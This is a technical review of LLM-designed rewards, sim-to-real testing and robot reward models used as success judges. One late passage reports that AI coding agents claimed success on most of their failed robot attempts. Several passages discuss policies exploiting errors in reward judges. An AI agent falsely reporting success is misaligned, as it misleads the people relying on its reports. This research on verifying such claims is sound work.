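| With safety instructions | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without safety instructions | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |

The faster simulated robot dragged three feet and its hip along the ground. On hardware, it fell face-first at the starting line. A search that selected policies only by simulated score would have picked this one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for safety, though, because the instructions to GPT-4 also specified the torso height. Some of the improvement may come from a person's more detailed description of the gait.

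The next table shows how steps 2 and 3 narrowed four of the parameters in a printed example:

| Parameter | Values tested | Policy still worked | GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

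The friction test ruled out no values, not even 0, perhaps because the simulator averages the friction of the foot and the floor. GPT-4 could have left parameters out, but in this example it kept all 13 and only narrowed the ranges. Narrowing them is useful because the program changes only one parameter at a time, and a policy that can handle either half-strength motors or 5 kg of extra mass may not handle both together.

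### Results on the quadruped

Ma and colleagues ran the policies on a five-metre track in their lab. The human-designed system used a published reward and published randomisation ranges for the same robot. The last five rows keep DrEureka's reward and change only the randomisation:

| System | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 settings | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
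| DrEureka, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| No randomisation | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| Human-designed ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
| Full workable ranges | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 ± 0.58 |
| Random choices within workable ranges | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 ± 1.80 |
| GPT-4 without the workable ranges | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 ± 1.25 |

The paper's headline result is that DrEureka's policies were 34% faster and went 20% farther than the human-designed system across several surfaces. On the lab track, the best setting was 39% faster and went 20% farther, while the settings on average were 26% faster and went 11% farther. The average is the fairer figure because Ma and colleagues used the physical tests themselves to identify the best setting. They could not choose it in simulation because each policy had trained under different simulated physics.

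The track's length also limits the comparison. The best policy always reached the end, so 20% is the largest possible lead in distance. Training differed too, since the human-designed policy was trained to follow many speeds, while DrEureka's was trained only for 2 m/s. Ma and colleagues put little weight on the ranking and care more about whether the method can produce a working robot at all.

They trained with three random seeds per setting but don't state how many times each policy ran on the track. The spreads in the table are consistent with small samples. For instance, three runs of 4, 4 and 5 metres would give exactly the 4.33 ± 0.58 reported for the full workable ranges. Many of the smaller differences could therefore be due to chance.

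When GPT-4 had to choose ranges without knowing which values the policy could handle, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously. Many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection, and Ma and colleagues counted those trials as zero. The failure suggests that GPT-4 had not simply memorised the published human ranges.

Random choices within the workable ranges did worse than no randomisation, so GPT-4's choices probably helped too. Ma and colleagues also tried two standard search methods that adjust the ranges after each round of robot tests. Starting from the workable ranges, these reached 1.46 and 1.28 m/s but took 10 and 20 hours, compared with 3 hours for DrEureka.

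On artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet, DrEureka's best policy matched or beat the human-designed one.

### Turning a cube and walking on a yoga ball

In the cube task, a robot hand with 16 joints had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible. The policy received the joint angles but not the cube's position. DrEureka's best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians (about one and a half turns), compared with 3.24 radians for the human-designed policy. That is 2.9 times as far, or 190% more, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as "nearly 300% more". On average, DrEureka's policies turned the cube 4.67 radians and dropped it after 16 seconds, whereas the human-designed policy never dropped it.

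A difference between the two rewards may explain part of the gap. The human-written reward stopped increasing once rotation reached 0.25 radians per second, which comes to 5 radians in 20 seconds. GPT-4's reward continued to rise above that speed but levelled off, so even an extremely high reading could add at most 1.25 per step.

In the yoga ball task, the Go1 had to balance and walk on a 34-inch ball. The task was new, with no human-designed system for comparison. The simulator could model only a rigid ball, so the prompt to GPT-4 described the real ball as hollow and bouncy. In the lab, a person held the robot on a horizontal strap to keep it nearby without lifting it. The robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, longer than the 10.7 seconds in simulation, where the physics varied widely. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on for over four minutes on grass, pavements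 and wooden bridges, and it recovered when someone kicked the ball.

The task still depended on earlier work with real robots, because the simulator predicted the motors' torque with a neural network trained on logs from a physical robot.

### AnyBipe's safety checks and reality gap

DrEureka sends all its policies to the robot, which is risky for a two-legged machine that falls easily. *AnyBipe* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2024) tests policies in a second simulator first. In each of five rounds, it trains 16 candidates in IsaacGym and runs the best three in Gazebo or MuJoCo. A policy that exploits an error in one simulator may fail in another that calculates contacts differently.

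The safety check has two levels. A policy fails the basic level if the robot falls, hits itself, or exceeds a joint or torque limit. The second level gives warnings for hard footfalls, abrupt commands, high total torque or a strongly tilted body. If the policy passes the basic level, a script can load it onto the robot automatically. Yao and colleagues recommend having a supervisor present, and the system records any manual stop as a failure.

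People reviewed 240 policies for each of three robots to test these checks. For the P1, a small two-legged robot with point feet, the reviewers judged 94% of the policies that passed the basic check to be safe, and the check passed 96% of those they judged safe. But the reviewers watched the policies in simulation, so these figures don't show how often a policy that passes is safe on hardware. The P1's version of the check also lacked the tests for self-collision and hard footfalls.

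To measure the gap between simulation and reality, AnyBipe recalculates the reward terms from the physical robot's sensors. The user supplies a table that matches each simulator variable to a sensor reading. Three of the P1's terms came out as follows:

| Reward term | Training simulator | Second simulator | Robot | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 m/s (target 1.0) |
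| Turning speed | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.06 rad/s (target 0.10) |
| Standing still | −5.35 | −6.16 | −11.20 | Stood for 5.8 s (target 30) |

The second simulator revealed about 70% of the drop in performance for turning, but only 14% of the drop for standing still. A single overall score could have hidden the standing problem, because the robot walked well.

### Revising the reward after physical trials

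AnyBipe adds these physical scores to the next prompt, so the language model can revise the terms that transferred badly. Over five rounds, the P1's best simulated score rose from 14.7 to 25.6, compared with 19.2 for a human-written reward. The final policy then walked on carpet, hard and soft ground, and stairs.

The physical feedback may not have caused the improvement. The other two robots ran only in simulation, and their scores rose too, in one case from 10.2 to 67.0. Yao and colleagues did not run the P1 search without the physical scores, which would have tested this directly.

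Revising a reward this way is hard partly because a robot can't measure everything a simulator can. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) notes that rewards often need signals, such as body velocity and foot contact, that were unavailable on its Go2 robot. The researchers had to measure performance by hand in constant-speed trials. Instead of revising the reward, they used the robot's sensor data to correct the simulator's motor model.

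Other recent projects also leave the reward alone:

- *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) estimates each robot's physical parameters from data and then trains without randomising the robot's dynamics, though it still varies pushes, terrain and ground friction.
- *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) corrects a learned model of the robot's motion with recorded real trajectories, then retrains the policy inside that model.
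- Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, adjust the policy on the robot itself under safety constraints. A very small adjustment was enough to restore a Go2's jump and trot.

CoRAL comes closer to reward revision. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), CoRAL uses a language model to write cost functions (rewards with the sign reversed) for tasks with a lot of contact. Feedback from the interaction can then change either the physical model or the cost function. But CoRAL plans motions directly rather than training a policy.

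A comparison like AnyBipe's can help engineers decide whether to change the simulator or the reward. If a reward term scores well in simulation but badly on the robot, the simulator is the first thing to suspect. If the term scores well in both and the robot still moves badly, the reward is probably missing something.

### Programs instead of a trained policy

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (October 2026) introduced RAX, which doesn't use a reward function. A coding agent tries actions on the physical robot, looks at the results and writes control programs in Python. It saves a program only after the program has succeeded without supervision. If a saved program later encounters a situation it can't handle, it raises an error called "Unsure" and returns control to the agent, which can then fix the code.

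The agent learns on the real robot, which avoids the gap between simulation and reality. The method still needs a reliable way to recognise success, and it builds on existing low-level controllers, so it suits picking up and moving objects better than learning to balance.

*ENPIRE* (2026) also uses coding agents on physical robots, but to improve policies. Before the agents start this work, people help them set up safety limits, an automatic test of success and a way to reset the task. This setup is needed only once, and adding more robots shortens the search.

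### A practical order of tests

The cheapest and safest tests should come first, because each one can spare the robot some bad policies:

| Test | What it can reject | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks | Invalid rewards, randomisation that has no effect | Bad behaviour |
| Perturbed simulation | Policies that work only with the default physics | Errors shared by every simulated condition |
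| Second simulator | Policies that exploit the first simulator, excessive torque, falls | Errors that both simulators share |
| Restrained hardware | Jerky motion, overloaded motors, wrong delays or sensor signs | Falls that the restraint prevents |
| Free operation | Slipping, drifting, falls on new surfaces | Rare failures |

*HARBOR* (2026), a framework for automated robot training, includes checks of the first kind. It confirms that the reward is finite and that its terms combine to the total at every step, and it tests the randomised parameters with exact values. For the simulated stages, Wu, Guo and colleagues developed a set of tests meant to predict how well a policy will transfer (*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*). Perturbed simulations should vary parameters together as well as one at a time, since a real robot may have a weak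 motor and be on a slippery floor at the same time.

In restrained tests, the strap or harness should be slack or horizontal, as in the yoga-ball test, so that it doesn't carry the robot's weight. The first runs should be slow, with a torque limit and a person ready to cut the power. Unrestrained runs can start on a short, flat track and move on to other surfaces.

The number of free runs matters more than the length of any one video. If a policy completes three independent runs without falling, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten runs without a fall lower that limit to 26%, and thirty lower it to just under 10%.

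## How well general robot reward models judge success

When a task has no formula for success, a general robot reward model can score each attempt for progress or success from a video and a sentence describing the task. It doesn't need the simulator's variables, so in principle one model could serve as the verifier for many tasks and robots. Several groups published such models in 2026, and the models' accuracy varies a lot between robots and tasks.

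### Matching images to sentences

An early approach, from 2023, used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, u, and a sentence into another list, v. The reward for a video frame is the cosine similarity between the two:

r = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. To prepare, the designer only has to write a sentence such as "the drawer is open".

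CLIP learned from whole pictures and their captions, which rarely mention small differences in position. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, a cup resting there would get nearly the same caption as one held 2 cm above it, but only the first shows the task finished. A single frame also can't show whether a half-open drawer is opening or closing. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, say that scores from vision-language models (VLMs) can miss subtle changes in a task because the models' spatial and temporal reasoning is limited.

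### How current models learn to judge

Newer models take several frames or a whole video as input, and most of them train on recordings of robots. The main difficulty is that too few of these recordings show failures. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, consists mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on successes could learn to give every attempt the highest score.

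In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made examples of failure from videos of successful attempts in two ways. First, they kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress on putting the pepper on a shelf and no progress on cleaning the pot. Language models wrote the new instructions, and a VLM threw out examples whose labels didn't fit. Second, they cut successful videos short, before the task was finished.

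*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) labels individual frames by progress. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t is labeled t/T, so the frame halfway through counts as 50% done. These labels take no effort to produce, but they equate elapsed time with progress, so a robot that pauses for five seconds still appears to advance. They also make no sense for a failed attempt, in which the robot may complete most of the task and then drop the object.

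Robometer therefore also learns from comparisons, by predicting which of two videos shows the task done better. A failed attempt can then be ranked below a successful one without an exact score. Other pairs match a video of the right task with one of the wrong task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards to imitate lost progress. The training data contain over a million recordings, including many failures, from 21 kinds of robot.

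In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate versions of one VLM. One identifies which of two frames is closer to the goal, one estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and one classifies the task as complete or incomplete. RoboJev (Chen, 2026), released in October, estimates only the probability of success. It takes as input ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera.

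TOPReward needs no robot training at all. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, show an ordinary VLM the video so far, state that it completes the task, and ask whether this is true. Instead of reading the answer, they read the probability that the model gives to the word "True":

r_t = log p("True" | video up to time t, instruction)

If that probability rises from 1% to 60% during an attempt, the score rises from −4.6 to −0.5. Using this score avoids asking the VLM to state a percentage, which open models tend to do badly.

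### Ranking, detecting and rewarding

Suppose a reward model scores two successful attempts at 0.45 and 0.40, and two failures at 0.20 and 0.10. It ranks both successes above both failures, which is enough to choose the best of several policies. But if only scores above 0.5 count as success, it classifies all four attempts as failures.

Serving as a reward during training is harder still, because the policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. A model can do well on a fixed set of videos and still be a poor reward. The studies tested different combinations of these abilities:

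| Model | Ranking attempts | Detecting success | Reward for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | Indirectly, through ratings from 1 to 5 | No separate test | Physical arm |
| Robometer | Yes | Yes, by flagging failures | Physical arms |
| TOPReward | Yes | Only without a fixed threshold | Only to weight demonstrations |
| Large Reward Models | Mainly frames within an attempt | Yes | Simulated arm, and to weight real attempts |
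| RoboJev | Yes | Yes | No |

### Rating attempts from 1 to 5

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues (not the group behind RDA) published the broadest comparison of models, in which 22 VLMs rated 2,831 attempts by 14 kinds of robot. A rating of 1 means no progress, 3 means partial completion and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. A person checked every label, and the researchers dropped those that the video didn't support.

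They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's rating and the correct one:

MAE = (|r̂₁ − r₁| + |r̂₂ − r₂| + … + |r̂_N − r_N|) / N

If the correct ratings are 5, 3, 1 and 4 and the model outputs 4, 3, 2 and 4, the absolute errors are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.5. A model that always output 3 would have an MAE of 1.2 if all five ratings were equally common.

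| Model | MAE, whole benchmark | MAE, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Training on robot videos reduced Qwen3-VL 8B's error from 0.892 to 0.665. The resulting model, RoboReward 8B, ranked first, just ahead of GPT-5 mini, which had no such training.

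The last column is more informative because RoboArena contains 1,000 attempts by real policies, with progress scored by people. Most of the failures in the rest of the benchmark come from the same relabelling and cutting that produced RoboReward's training data, which gives RoboReward an advantage. The headline figure averages over the benchmark's subsets, so RoboArena accounts for less than 5% of the result, judging by the reported figures, even though it supplies 35% of the attempts.

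A further test supports this concern. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without artificial failures, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole benchmark but barely changed on the RoboArena subset, from 0.806 to 0.797. The artificial failures helped the model recognise other artificial failures, but not the real ones in RoboArena. However, that subset covers only one type of robot, and the training data already included real failures from the same source.

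Accuracy also varied widely between robots. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on a dataset from a two-armed robot, more than twice its average. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.283 to 1.366 across datasets. A model with a good average may therefore still be inaccurate on a particular robot.

The MAE also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. An error of about 0.67 could mean that two ratings in three are off by one, or that one in six scores a complete failure as a perfect success or the reverse. The second pattern would do much more damage in training.

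### Ranking attempts

Many papers test progress scores with value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how consistently the score rises during a successful video. A VOC of 1 means that the score rises throughout. A score based only on elapsed time would also get a VOC of 1, so this test can't show that a model's score depends on progress in the task.

Liang and colleagues compared VOC with a test of whole attempts, using new recordings that none of the compared models had been trained on. The recordings cover six kinds of robot (counting human hands as one), three of which also appear in Robometer's training data. The test of whole attempts uses Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of attempts at the same task that a model ranks in the right order, minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. Without ties, τ = 0.64 means 82% of the pairs are in the right order.

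| What Robometer trained on | VOC | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

VOC was almost the same for all three versions, but τ doubled. This is good evidence for training on comparisons and real failures, and a reason to give little weight to a high VOC on its own.

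RoboReward's 4B and 8B models had τ values of 0.50 and 0.47 in the same test. Some of the gap may come from their five-point scale. If two attempts both score 4, the pair counts as neither right nor wrong, which pulls τ towards zero.

The results for TOPReward conflict. Its developers measured a VOC of 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.86 for Robometer on 497 successful videos covering 113 real tasks. Liang and colleagues measured 0.40 for TOPReward and 0.94 for Robometer on their own videos. Both groups ran TOPReward on an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The prompt format may explain part of the difference, because Chen and colleagues found that putting the question in the usual chat format can make the scores much worse.

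The two groups also disagree about which model responds more to the instruction. Chen and colleagues scored 20 videos against 20 instructions, rescaled the scores so that each video and each instruction counted equally, and measured the share of the total score that went to the correct pairs. The share was 42% for TOPReward and 15% for Robometer, compared with 5% for guessing. In a similar test by Liang and colleagues, Robometer matched videos to instructions best. Neither ranking is safe to rely on until someone runs both models on the same videos with each group's recommended prompt.

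### Detecting success on unfamiliar robots

Two measures from Chen's RoboJev tests show how a model can perform differently at ranking and detection. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model labels correctly, using a threshold of 0.5 here.

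Chen used 268 attempts by the SO-101, a small low-cost arm that appears in RoboJev's training data, and 459 attempts from labs and set-ups absent from that data. The 459 attempts come from test data that Liang and colleagues collected.

| Model | Images seen | SO-101, balanced accuracy | Other labs, balanced accuracy | Other labs, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10, plus final views | 95.2% | 78.2% | 0.890 |
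| JEV-27B-VL (RoboJev's starting model) | 10, plus final views | 88.1% | 79.4% | 0.900 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% | 0.865 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% | 0.862 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 92.5% | 74.4% | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 0.861 |
| Robometer-4B | Whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% | 0.818 |

Robometer ranked successes above failures fairly reliably, with an AUROC of 0.818, but its balanced accuracy was only ten points better than guessing. It may just need a different score threshold for separating success from failure. Anyone using it to detect success should set that threshold with labelled attempts on their own robot.

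Training on robot videos made RoboJev seven points more accurate on the SO-101 but didn't help in the other labs, where the model it was trained from did slightly better. Wu and colleagues found much the same with their completion model, which was 69.2% accurate before training and 69.4% after.

The GPT-6 and Claude models come from the second half of 2026 and had no special training for this test. On the SO-101 they were about as accurate as RoboJev, even though they saw only four images. In the other labs they were wrong on roughly a fifth to a quarter of attempts. More images might help a little, since the AUROC of RoboJev's starting model was 0.880 with four images and 0.900 with ten, although the prompt also changed.

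An accuracy of 78% is weak for training. Suppose a policy succeeds on 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge labels 78% of both successes and failures correctly. It rewards about 16 of the 20 successes and 18 of the 80 failures, so more than half of the rewarded attempts are failures.

Chen had a person label videos of 200 robot attempts from public datasets, and 65 were too unclear to tell whether the robot had succeeded. On the other 135, RoboJev and the GPT-6 and Claude models were all 93% to 94% accurate. Better cameras might therefore improve success judgments as much as a better model would.

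TOPReward also separated successes from failures well, with no robot training. On 150 successes and 129 failures by arms of the SO-101 family, its AUROC was 0.965 with a 32-billion-parameter VLM, compared with 0.930 for Robometer. Chen and colleagues call this success detection, but AUROC doesn't use a threshold for declaring success, so the result mainly shows that TOPReward tends to rank successes above failures.

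### Precision and recall on LIBERO

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, because they built neither of the judges they compared. They used about 10,000 attempts from each of four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for a robot arm. The simulator recorded which attempts actually succeeded.

Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepted. Two of the groups show the range:

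| Task group | Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Qwen3-VL | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| Object | Robometer | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Goal | Qwen3-VL | 61.1% | 24.5% |
| Goal | Robometer | 27.5% | 8.9% |

Both judges were reliable on the Object tasks. On the Goal tasks, Robometer missed 91% of the successes, and nearly three-quarters of the attempts it accepted were failures. Its training data included LIBERO recordings, so unfamiliar scenes can't fully explain these errors.

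Strict thresholds probably account for some of the low recall. Robometer counted an attempt as a success only if it was at least 85% confident, and Qwen3-VL only if it judged the attempt successful in at least four of five answers. But stricter thresholds normally raise precision, so they can't explain why Robometer counted so many failures as successes.

### Training policies on the scores

Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward as a reward on a physical WidowX arm. They started with a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it with 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning per task. One version got its rewards from a person, who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. The others got a rating from 1 to 5 at the end of each attempt.

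| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's rewards produced 64% of the improvement that the person's rewards did on the first task and 88% on the second. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so these percentages are approximate. If the two rewards were equally good on the monkey task, a gap of 25 percentage points or more would appear by chance about 19% of the time. The lead over Gemini is harder to attribute to chance.

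Liang and colleagues ran a similar test with a different arm and a stronger starting policy. Robometer supplied the reward and determined when each attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. Success on a simple task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% with RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

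Wu and colleagues compared four reward models in simulation, using the same learning algorithm for all of them:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% ± 3.3 |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% ± 1.9 |
| Large Reward Models (progress) | 58.9% ± 2.2 |
| Robometer-4B | 57.4% ± 1.2 |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% ± 1.9 |
| TOPReward | 51.1% ± 1.6 |

Two of the four models left the policy slightly worse than before. Each row comes from a single training run, and the ± figures cover only repeated evaluations of the same policy, so the exact order could easily change. Even the simulator's own reward added only five points, which makes it hard to tell the models apart.

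How the reward uses a score also matters. Wu and colleagues gave the policy the progress estimate itself as its reward at every step. If success ends the attempt, the policy can then collect more reward by hovering near the goal than by finishing, and a more accurate progress model wouldn't fix this. Repeated bonuses in generated reward functions can cause the same problem.

In all three of these tests, the researchers' own model beat the other reward models. Wang and colleagues had no stake in either Qwen3-VL or Robometer, so their LIBERO study is a useful check. They trained policies inside a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would see after each action. Before this training, the policies succeeded 43.4% of the time on average. When the world model had not been trained on the target tasks, success rose to 49.4% with Qwen3-VL as the judge and 50.6% with Robometer.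 It fell to 31.7% when the judge was a small classifier trained on ten demonstrations per task group.

On the Goal tasks, Robometer was a much less accurate judge than Qwen3-VL, but the policy trained on its scores gained 9.6 points, compared with 4.6 for the policy trained on Qwen3-VL's. With a second world model, trained on ten demonstrations, the gains were 1.0 for Robometer and 6.0 for Qwen3-VL. The accuracy test used videos from the simulator, while training used videos from the world model, which may partly explain why accuracy didn't match the gains. Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between a judge's accuracy and the success of the policies trained with it, but they compared versions of one model on three simulated tasks. Accuracy on recorded videos is a reasonable way to reject bad judges, but it doesn't reliably show which of two usable judges will train the better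 policy.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on a physical arm. After training in the world model with Qwen3-VL as the judge, the arm succeeded in 86 of 120 trials across four tasks, up from 60. During training, they accepted a success only if Qwen3-VL also approved a second generated video of the same actions, which filters out some of the world model's errors.

### Choosing which recordings to learn from

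A safer use of these models is to score recordings that already exist. The policy then imitates the better ones and can't search for new ways to exploit scoring errors. Chen and colleagues used TOPReward to give more weight to the useful parts of 50 demonstrations per task. Over six tasks on a physical arm, the average share of subtasks completed was 68%, up from 48% when all the demonstrations were weighted equally.

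A reward model that judges success poorly can make a policy worse. Wu and colleagues had two models score 60 attempts per task by a physical robot, then retrained the policy on the higher-scoring attempts. With their own progress model, the success rate improved on all four tasks. With the original Qwen3-VL, it rose from 8% to 95% for pulling a tissue out of a box but fell from 47% to 18% for opening a drawer.

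### Mistakes and recovery

When a robot drops a bottle and picks it up again, its progress score should fall and then rise. A model that scores this correctly gets a lower VOC, because VOC is highest when the score keeps rising. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, from October 2026, introduced ReSTEP, a dataset with labels on the frames in which mistakes happen. It has 3,156 recordings of one robot doing two jobs: handling parcels, and scanning and storing medicine bottles.

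The study tested two progress models on ReSTEP, its own REMORA and an earlier one called SARM, both trained for these specific tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average errors on the bottle task were similar, at 0.033 and 0.035. REMORA's estimates were much smoother, but SARM's were closer to the correct order. The study didn't test RoboReward, Robometer or any other general model, so it is still unknown how well these follow a mistake and a recovery.

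ReSTEP would also need a separate score for mistakes. Mistakes make up about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle task and less than 0.1% in the parcel task, so a model could miss them and still have a low average error. Every recording ends in success, so the dataset can't test success detection.

### How much locomotion the tests cover

All the results above come from robots handling objects, so they don't show how well a general reward model judges walking, running or jumping. The closest evidence for gaits is still the VLM ratings in ROOT, which could be high even when the measured gait score was close to zero.

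Some of these models would struggle to judge a gait because they use so few images. If a four-legged robot takes two strides a second for ten seconds, RoboJev's ten evenly spaced frames would be about 1.1 seconds apart, with more than two full strides between frames. The frames could show that the robot stayed upright and moved forward, but not the order in which its feet landed. Foot contacts from the simulator or the robot's sensors are a better basis for judging a trot.

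## Why a verifier as broad as a language model is hard to build

Verifiers work on a narrower range of tasks than language models, which can write a reward function for trotting or for wiping a table from a one-sentence description. Foot contacts are a good way to verify a trot, but they can't show whether a robot has wiped a table properly. Someone has to build a dependable score for each task, or train a judge on a limited set of recordings and hope that it works on other tasks.

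A verifier gives a verdict on a recorded attempt at a task that a user has described. To be as broad as the language model that writes the reward functions, its verdicts would have to match a careful person's for every description a user might type and every attempt a search might produce. The language model, by contrast, needs to write only one good candidate reward function for each description.

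A language model can write a plausible reward mostly from knowledge contained in text and code, such as the fact that a drawer has a handle, but judging an attempt requires evidence of what physically happened. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 robot verifiers, gives four reasons why judging robot attempts is harder than checking mathematics or code. Sensors show the result only imperfectly, and every test of a policy may use up robot time. Some verdicts have to come before the attempt ends, because one wrong action can damage the hardware. Success also comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no verdict leaves out much of the information about how well the attempt went.

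They also found that, across the four families of verifier they compared, a high score becomes less informative about the task as verdicts get easier to obtain and more frequent.

### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. His five conditions are that people agree on what a good solution is, that a check takes seconds, that many checks can run at once, that the verdict closely tracks quality, and that solutions can be ranked by degree. Robot tasks meet them to very different extents:

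| Condition | Walking at a set speed, in simulation | Clearing a table, on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | High for speed and falls, lower for a natural gait | Partial, since people disagree about what to throw away |
| Speed | Seconds to score a policy, but often hours to train it | Minutes per attempt, plus time to reset the table |
| Many at once | Thousands of simulated robots | One attempt per robot |
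| Low noise | Good for speed, poor for style | Objects block the camera's view |
| Ranking by degree | Easy, from the speed error | Someone has to decide how much a broken plate costs |

Reward design works well for locomotion mainly because a simulator can run many tests in parallel and measure the results exactly. Walking on real hardware loses both advantages. Household tasks gain them in simulation, but someone still has to write a rule for when a table counts as cleared.

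Wei adds that work done in advance can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics problem. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* calls this privileged information, because the system won't have it on new problems. A simulator's record of every object's position is also privileged information, and a robot in someone's kitchen doesn't have it.

The main evidence for the law is that AI has solved most benchmarks that are easy to verify. But Wei notes that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions, so this record is weak evidence about tasks that don't. Robots can also learn some hard-to-verify tasks by imitating demonstrations. The law is more convincing as an explanation of why trial-and-error search works so well on some tasks than as a limit on what robots can learn.

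### Is checking easier than doing?

Checking a solution is not always easier than producing one, although the idea of pairing a fast generator with a reliable verifier assumes that it is. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but deciding whether a given large number is the product of exactly two primes is far harder. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

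The generator can make verification easier by supplying evidence along with its solution. Given the two primes, for example, the verifier can easily check their product. The verifier can also reject anything unclear and request another attempt. For a robot putting a cup on a shelf, a strict verifier can require that the cup stand well away from the edge, in full view, with the gripper open. It would reject some real successes, but that is acceptable if the search produces enough successes overall.

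The objection becomes stronger when a search selects candidates for passing the check, because the verifier must then correctly judge the attempts most likely to fool it, including ones that look clear. A second model could help by looking for faults, since a specific fault is often easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. For example, one look at the video is enough to check the claim that "the left hand leaves the package after four seconds." But an attempt may still have a fault that the second model didn't find.

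There is some evidence that a model can judge an attempt better than the agent that made it. *RUIBench* (2026) compares interfaces through which coding agents control robots. Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A separate judge saw only the final images, which the agents had already received, and caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The judge of Codex's attempts was the same model that made them, restarted without the earlier conversation.

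These percentages cover only false claims, and a judge that rejected everything would catch all of them. The agents also hadn't trained against the judge, so the test gives little evidence of how it would handle attempts that a search had selected for passing it.

### When good policies are rare

Suppose 5% of the policies in a search are good, and the verifier accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 policies, it accepts 45 of the 50 good ones and 95 of the 950 bad ones. Only 45 of the 140 accepted policies, or 32%, are good. In general, the share is

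pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where p is the share of good policies in the search, a is the share of good ones that the verifier accepts, and b is the share of bad ones that it accepts.

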